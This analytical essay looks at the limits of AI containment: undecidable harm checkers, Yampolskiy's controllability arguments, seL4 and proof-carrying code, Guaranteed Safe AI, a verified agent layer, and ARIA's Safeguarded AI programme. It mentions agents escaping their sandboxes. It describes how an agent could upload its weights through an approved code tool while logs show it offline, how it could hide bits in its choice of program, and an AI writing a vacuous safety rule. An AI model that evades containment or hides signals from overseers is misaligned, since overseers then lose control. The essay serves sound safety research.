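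Programs written to defeat a particular checker gave very different results. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program built from that checker's own code, at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full number of steps was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

Low error rates on ordinary programs are therefore good evidence that a checker will catch accidentally harmful programs, but poor evidence that it will stop a superintelligence trying to get past it. Keeping the checker's code secret would make the attack harder, because the attacker needs that code to build it. But a capable system might steal the code or learn enough about the checker by watching which programs it blocks.

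### The reply from Cambridge

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge expressed concern about popular summaries that presented the theorem as proof that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences.

Its main point is that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose which program to build. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can see that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and stops will do just that. Engineers can also write their programs to be easier to check.

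CSER recognises that Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, but answers that engineers could design the AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. It argues that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, so a useful system would choose routines that are likely to finish and help. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected restricted programs as too weak for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which they think require a general programming language and input from the whole world.

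CSER says only that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice and that this could be a great source of risk.

### An AI that writes and runs code

Choosing one program doesn't avoid the problem if that program can run all the others. For example, an assistant that runs whatever code a user pastes in is a single, fixed program, but no procedure can correctly predict for every piece of code whether the assistant will do harm, because the user might paste in HaltHarm. CSER's case therefore depends on its proposal to restrict what the AI runs.

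Taken literally, that proposal fails for an AI that writes and runs its own code, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did. Developers could confine a system to a fixed library of routines, but the system would then be much less useful for programming and research, and competitors would be tempted to drop the restriction. CSER might reply that a system able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones. It notes that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but acts for reasons. This is true, but it is reassuring only if the AI's reasons are good.

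The proposal works better if developers let the AI run any computation but restrict what the computation can reach. If HaltHarm runs on a machine with no network connection and no harmful commands, nothing happens when it gets to its second instruction, so the developers don't have to predict whether it will get there.

Kang and Kim warn that a barrier works only if it covers every way out, so relying on one replaces a question about the program with a question about the barrier. OpenAI's agents escaped through a route that their barrier didn't cover. Still, engineers design the barrier and can keep it simple, so checking it should be far easier than judging everything a superintelligence might write. A barrier would not stop harm through a permitted route, such as advice that people follow.

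An AI that can rewrite itself is a harder case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general test for alignment exists, but argues that people could build an endless list of aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. It would also require every system to stop after finitely many steps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that checking one finite system doesn't help once the system can turn itself into another. Using Rice's theorem, it finds that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will stay safe after a modification. Appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI that somebody had to check.

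Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting guarantee of safety. That seems too strong for particular systems. If an AI could only switch between ten versions of itself, and people had checked all ten, it could keep changing without losing the guarantee. He would probably answer that such a system is no longer general. The example still suggests that a self-modifying system should refuse any change that nobody has shown to be safe.

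### Blocking whatever cannot be proved safe

A conservative test can be applied to every program, allowing only those it can prove safe and blocking the rest. For example, a checker might allow a program if its text contains no harmful command, or if a trial run in isolation finishes within 1,000 steps without executing one.

This checker blocks HaltHarm for all three programs in the table. It is right about the countdown but wrong about the program that keeps adding one, which would never harm anybody. It blocks the Goldbach search without determining whether the conjecture is true. The checker always finishes, and it never allows a program that would carry out the harmful command.

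The theorem does not rule out a conservative checker, because its refusals carry less information than a TRUE or FALSE from Harm. If a perfect checker blocks HaltHarm, then T stops. A conservative checker may block HaltHarm only because it failed to find a proof that the program is harmless, so its refusal does not show whether T stops, and nobody can use the checker to solve the halting problem.

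A checker that requires proof of safety will block some harmless programs, and no improvement to the checker can prevent this completely. Pérez-Acle shows why with a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept. If it finds one, it does something forbidden, and otherwise it does nothing. A reliable checker can never approve this program, because approval would make it dangerous. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is harmless but blocked. Making an exception for it creates a new checker, for which somebody can build another such program.

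Refusing that program would do little harm, but cruder checkers also refuse useful ones. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple type with three, four and five internal states. A checker that approved only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state machines. More careful methods did much better on a different collection, all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a small language. They classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe and made no mistakes.

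Conservative tests are already in use. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe. The usefulness of such a test depends on whether people need the harmless programs it refuses. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can work perfectly if some checkable list includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Such a list might be short for a payroll system, but the most valuable programs for a superintelligence doing original research may be the new and complicated ones that a checker is least likely to prove safe.

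A conservative test also enforces only the rule it contains. "Never send this command" is precise enough to check, but it covers only one way of harming people. Positive duties, such as the clause about inaction in Asimov's First Law, are even harder to check. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, watching a program can't prove that it will always comply. It can't prove that the program has broken the rule either, because a late answer may still arrive.

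### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that the problem goes well beyond checking programs. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he claims that people can't fully control an advanced AI by any method, and that they can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

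His case combines mathematical results, evidence and philosophical argument, which differ a good deal in strength. The undecidability theorems are proven, with the limits already described. Gumbau Mezquita defines Yampolskiy's term "unverifiability" precisely as the claim that no general checker can at once be infallible, cover every case and finish in a reasonable time. A conservative test stays within this limit by leaving some cases unproved.

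Yampolskiy also offers his own proof, based on the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys the order disobeys by doing so, and an AI that disobeys also fails to follow it, so neither is under complete control. This shows that nothing can satisfy every possible order, and a human employee couldn't carry out this one either. But an AI that reported the contradiction and waited would still be under control in the sense that matters here, because people could correct it or switch it off.

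Other theorems come from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that works as well as possible must contain a model of what it regulates. Yampolskiy infers from this that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. That follows only if control means steering everything the system does, since a fuse can limit the current in a house without containing a model of the appliances.

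Ashby's point that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect is more relevant. A thermostat, for example, can correct the temperature only after it has drifted. Small drifts don't matter in a house, but the same weakness could be fatal if a superintelligence's first error were irreversible.

Yampolskiy's empirical evidence is past AI failures and expert opinion. The failures show that control often breaks down, but not that it must. The experts he quotes disagree widely. One gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving the alignment problem within 20 years, while Baumann puts the chance of success, in a narrow sense, at about 80%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic himself, objects that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think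 of, so a single success would refute it.

The philosophical part concerns what people want from control. Yampolskiy imagines telling a self-driving car to stop. It might stop in the middle of the motorway, pull over safely, or guess that the passenger wants a toilet and drive to a rest stop. Under what he calls delegated control, it might take the passenger to the gym without being asked, because it judges that exercise would do them good. As the car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger is less exposed to bad orders but also decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have safety or control, but can't be certain of both.

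This is a real trade-off, but Yampolskiy's conclusion depends heavily on demanding certainty. A passenger who lets the car choose the route but can still take the wheel has given up some decisions without losing control. Yampolskiy allows that a system with limited capability and autonomy could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He rejects that compromise for superintelligence because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. But a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance, even if neither is acceptable.

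His best argument is about the burden of proof. He found no rigorous demonstration that people can control a superintelligence, and he notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing heavily in a solution. The lack of a demonstration counts against building the system first and assuming that a way to control it will turn up, though it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

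## What can be proved about a particular system

No general procedure can sort every program into harmful and harmless, but engineers can prove a good deal about a particular program, especially if they design it with the proof in mind. In formal verification, they specify in precise logical terms what the program must do and produce a mathematical proof that it always does so, which a computer then checks. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, the proof covers every possible input.

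### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel shows how much proof can achieve and how much work it takes. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. It controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so a mistake in it can undermine every other protection on the machine. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they proved that the C code always does what its specification requires. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

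The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification gives the effect of each operation, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what actually runs. To link two of these, the team defined when a state of the more detailed one matches a state of the simpler one. They then proved that

if c matches a, and the code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ that matches c′

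The two start in matching states, so they still match after any number of steps, and the code can never do anything the specification doesn't allow. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can take control of it by sending malformed requests.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which required showing that every operation preserves each one.

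Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years, because the tools now existed.

The proof also exposed a surprising number of mistakes. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects before verification of the C code properly began, and the verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

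Updating a proof after the code changes can take a lot of work. A simple new operation took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. That much rework would be a serious problem for AI developers, who change their systems all the time.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the result depends. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory mustn't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers the kernel's storage but not timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The original proof also assumed that the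 compiler was correct. The team later removed that assumption for some processors by proving that the binary code matches the C, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

Such a list shows a security engineer where to look, but it leaves out the risk that the specification itself is wrong. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof can't show whether the specification describes what users want. They point out that the specification is about a third of the size of the C code and easier to reason about, so people have a better chance of spotting a mistake in it.

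Nobody can verify a large AI model in the same way, because nobody can write a specification for what its billions of weights should compute. Researchers have looked for other things to verify, such as the programs an AI writes, the machines that run them, or the actions the surrounding software allows.

### Software that carries its own proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the company Beneficial AI Research, propose that computers run only programs that carry a proof that they meet certain requirements. AI would discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary software with such proofs, and "provably compliant hardware" would check that each proof is valid before running the program. This is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis for much simpler properties.

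Formal proofs are attractive because people don't have to trust whoever wrote them. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 binary digits. If the problem splits into two independent 20-digit parts, only about 2.1 million candidates remain. An AI good at choosing such splits could find proofs that people never would, and the same small program could still check them. A hostile AI could submit a false proof, but the checker would reject it at the first bad line. Tegmark and Omohundro would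 therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

A hostile AI would still have some influence through its choice of program. If 1,024 different programs meet the specification, the AI can hide 10 bits of information in its choice of which one to submit, and a long program leaves room for far more. Nora Ammann of ARIA discusses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. That seems practical for a question with one right answer, but there are countless ways to write most software. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the AI has.

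Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the requirement well beyond computers. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. The design program, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage. The devices would also detect tampering and erase their keys, as in the chip designs discussed earlier, and ideally would come with a proof that they detect every physically possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that an attacker could trigger these defences to disable a device.

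They also argue that proof is probably the only way to keep control. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct in principle, because a property that holds in every state of a finite machine can be proved by checking them all. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to write. A system may be safe even though nobody has found a proof, so the argument is a stronger reason to look for proofs than to distrust every system without one.

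### World models and kinds of guarantee

A proof about a program's output is enough if people care only about the output, but if they care about what happens afterwards, they also need a mathematical description of the program's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro.

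| Part | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predict the effects of the AI's output | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | State which effects are acceptable | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | Comprehensive rules in formal logic |
| Verifier | Show that the system meets the specification | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proven limit on the chance of failure |

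The task determines how much the world model has to cover. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions behave alike, and the model needs to cover little more than the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis system, Dalrymple and colleagues want a model of the human body and its environment, which is a much bigger job.

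The framework allows several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that something never happens, such as two machines running at once. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a room gets warmer than 15°C. A third, weaker still, is an estimate that is certain to approach the right answer if the computer runs for long enough. This kind can be misleading because the size of the error may be unknown when the computer stops.

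Every guarantee is relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken it over time. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, the confidence is 99% over 100 steps but 37% over 10,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took 17,613 logged actions. For 99% confidence over that many steps, a model could be wrong at most about once in 1.75 million steps, and it's hard to see how anyone would establish such a low rate for the open internet.

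One remedy is to prove less at a time. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one simple but trustworthy. A drone, for example, might have an AI pilot and a basic autopilot that can land it from most positions. Before each move, a checker works out whether the autopilot could still land the drone safely afterwards. If not, the autopilot takes over at once. The checker looks only a couple of steps ahead, but because it does so before every move, the drone stays safe for the whole flight. A monitor can also compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and switch to the autopilot if they differ.

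The checker would be a fully built-in protection, but it depends on the system always having a safe state to return to. A drone, for example, can return to one by landing. An AI that has published a secret can't undo that, so the checker would have to stop it before its first irreversible step.

### A proof that covers every request

Developers can avoid modelling most of the world if they verify only what an AI is allowed to do. An AI agent acts through a layer of ordinary software that opens the files and runs the tools specified in the model's output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal layer of this kind. They believe this was the first such proof for an agent framework.

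Their policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside a designated folder, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no content that may return any request at all. Moon and Varshney then had to show that

for every permitted state s and every request a, the layer's response obeys the policy and leaves the layer in another permitted state

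The layer starts in a permitted state, so the policy holds after any sequence of requests. Suppose the agent asks for a file of notes in its folder and then for a password file somewhere else. The layer opens the first and answers the second with an event that has no effect. The condition doesn't depend on where the request a came from, so the proof is the same for a random number generator as for a superintelligence that has studied the layer for years. The proof doesn't require predicting what the agent will ask for, so undecidability is no obstacle.

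Moon and Varshney connect this result to a more detailed model of the software by the same step-by-step matching that the seL4 team used. The proof covers that model but not the running Python program, which a compiler generates from the verified code. They tested the Python version with a mixture of permitted and forbidden requests.

Rules of this type can cover many of the most feared actions, including unauthorised network access, copying a model's weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring software. They can't cover the meaning of what an AI writes. A layer enforcing them can check the address on an email but not whether the message is a lie, so an agent can pressure a stranger by permitted email without breaking a rule.

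The guarantee also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified layer. Suppose a company wants to keep an agent off the internet, so it verifies a layer that refuses every network request. But the machine still has an ordinary network connection, and one of the approved tools runs Python code. The agent asks for that tool, which the policy allows, and the code opens a connection and uploads the model's weights. The proof remains valid because the layer never granted a network request. The layer's log would contain only approved tool calls, so anyone who relied on it would think the agent was offline.

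The company could remove the tool, which would make the agent much less useful for programming. It could also run the tool on a machine with no network connection, or rely on the operating system to block the traffic. But most operating systems are unverified. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have had. Running everything on a verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce this risk, though its proof also depends on assumptions.

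A proof of this kind wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents unless it had covered the routes they used to escape.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of the theorem, but a more capable AI would also be better at finding routes that its designers missed. The proof still reduces the number of places where such a route could exist. If the layer allows only a few narrow actions, engineers have a manageable list to check, but if it lets the agent run any command, they have to check almost the whole machine.

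### Objections to proving more

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define, which is why Asimov's First Law failed, and that substituting something easier to measure is dangerous. A substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a powerful system optimizes for it, just as exam results become a worse measure of learning when schools teach only to the exam.

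Their main answer is to start with properties that people can define, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right password or a DNA synthesiser that can't make listed pathogens. Ammann adds that a specification can mark some states as off limits, which is much easier than describing everything people value. This works well for a machine with one job but less well for a system that can do almost anything, because the people listing the forbidden states would have to anticipate whatever a superintelligence might think of. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

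The objection to world models is harder to answer. The critic Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that any guarantee would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers had used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson added that modeling the physical world requires detailed measurements of its starting state, which people rarely have.

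Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It may leave a quantity open within a range, as long as the true value always lies inside it. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second, whose stopping distance is

v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ measures the grip of the tyres and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is about 25 metres on a good road, where μ is 0.8, and 68 metres on a slippery one, where it is 0.3. A car that keeps 70 metres from any obstacle can therefore stop in time, ignoring reaction time, for any grip between those values. Nobody has to measure the road. But on ice, with μ at 0.1, the car needs 204 metres and the guarantee fails. The designers could widen the range to include ice, and the car would then have to keep such a large gap that it might be useless in traffic.

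Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Dickson doubts that anyone can build a provably safe DNA synthesiser, but Ammann thinks it may be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, so Ammann would combine it with a large store of antibodies against the proteins that fail, and admits that current technology can't do this.

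Zac Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic about proposals in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares what they require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists still don't know what much human RNA does. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind could be both correct and useful, and thought run-time monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The second objection seems unfair, because the monitor checks the assumptions behind the guarantee. But the first describes a real difficulty, as the car on ice shows.

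Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can carry out a complicated plan to take over only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. They infer that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while its overseers need a model that covers every plan it might choose. The AI might also understand the world in a way that nobody can write down and audit. Their fairest point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a formal model at least requires people to state them.

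Neural networks raise a different problem, because nobody can reason reliably about their inner workings. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly keep them out of finished systems. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary software could run a method just as efficiently once a network has found it. Researchers would use AI tools to extract the method and rewrite it as verifiable code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can explain its own methods, which could be too late. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it can't replace work on AI safety and that verified software couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

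Verifying a network's outputs is easier than verifying the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that their framework works even if nobody understands the AI, provided the verifier can check each output. Moon and Varshney's proof goes further, since it does not depend on the network at all. Both approaches avoid the problem of verifying the network only for effects that somebody has managed to specify.

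Even correct software can fail on faulty hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their hardware. Engineers usually protect against random faults by duplicating parts. If each of two parts fails once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million uses. That calculation no longer applies when an attacker finds a flaw in the design, because the attacker can exploit it in both parts at once and the failures are not independent.

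Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, such as the flexible guarantees for chips. People would still have to trust the chip factory, which they could at least inspect.

Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A superintelligence might well be able to do that, and a world model based on known physics would then miss some of what it could do. The framework's supporters therefore offer it as a way to use very capable AI more safely, and perhaps to strengthen society's defences before superintelligence arrives, but they haven't claimed that it guarantees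 safety for a superintelligence without limits.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of these ideas covered here. Dalrymple designed it to show that frontier AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

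In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would fund none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into open-source tools for modelling and proof.

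ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This mattered because a gatekeeper has little effect if people can run an equally dangerous model without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

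One possible project is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. ARIA also invited some teams to build verified security components and others to attack them, with applications due by 1 July 2026. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now has a more modest aim, but one better supported by evidence. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

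The programme has shifted from trying to guarantee what an AI does to protecting the things it might attack. This fits the technical evidence, since specifying what a firewall should do is far easier than specifying what an AI should do in the world. It also means that even if the programme succeeds, a capable AI could still cause harm wherever nobody has installed verified software.

### Cheaper proofs

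The effort a proof takes used to be the most obvious obstacle, and AI is reducing it quickly. Moon and Varshney had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 write the specification, the model and the proof. In four runs on two small agents, the proof checker Dafny accepted every final proof. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. The difference from seL4's 20 person-years is striking, though the comparison is rough because PocketFlow is much simpler.

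Proofs need to take less work because AI writes software faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust in the proofs to depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

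A specification can be wrong without anyone noticing. An AI that can see a program may write a rule that merely describes what the program already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety rules. They also tested each result by making two altered versions, one with most of the proof's content removed and one with a plausible mistake inserted. Dafny had to reject both.

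They then repeated the process, this time letting the AI see the code. The template for the safety rules suited the first agent, which reads files, but had no matching fields for the second, which retrieves information to answer questions. When the AI could see the second agent's code, it left one of the fields empty, so the rule about that field was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof was correct and passed all the tests, but the agent's important actions went unchecked. When the AI couldn't see the code, it used the field to represent something the agent actually did, so the rule applied to that behavior.

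Moon and Varshney suggest also testing whether each safety rule applies to something. This would catch an empty rule but not a mistaken one. For example, if an approved list of tools includes one that can send data anywhere, the AI can still prove that the layer follows the list.

One type of specification in Ammann's thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. This helps with Asimov's ambulance, because the comparison includes the danger to the patient if the ambulance stays parked. But somebody still has to set the limit, which isn't a technical choice, and the people exposed to the risk may disagree with the company that runs the system. ARIA is funding work on how such groups could settle these questions together.
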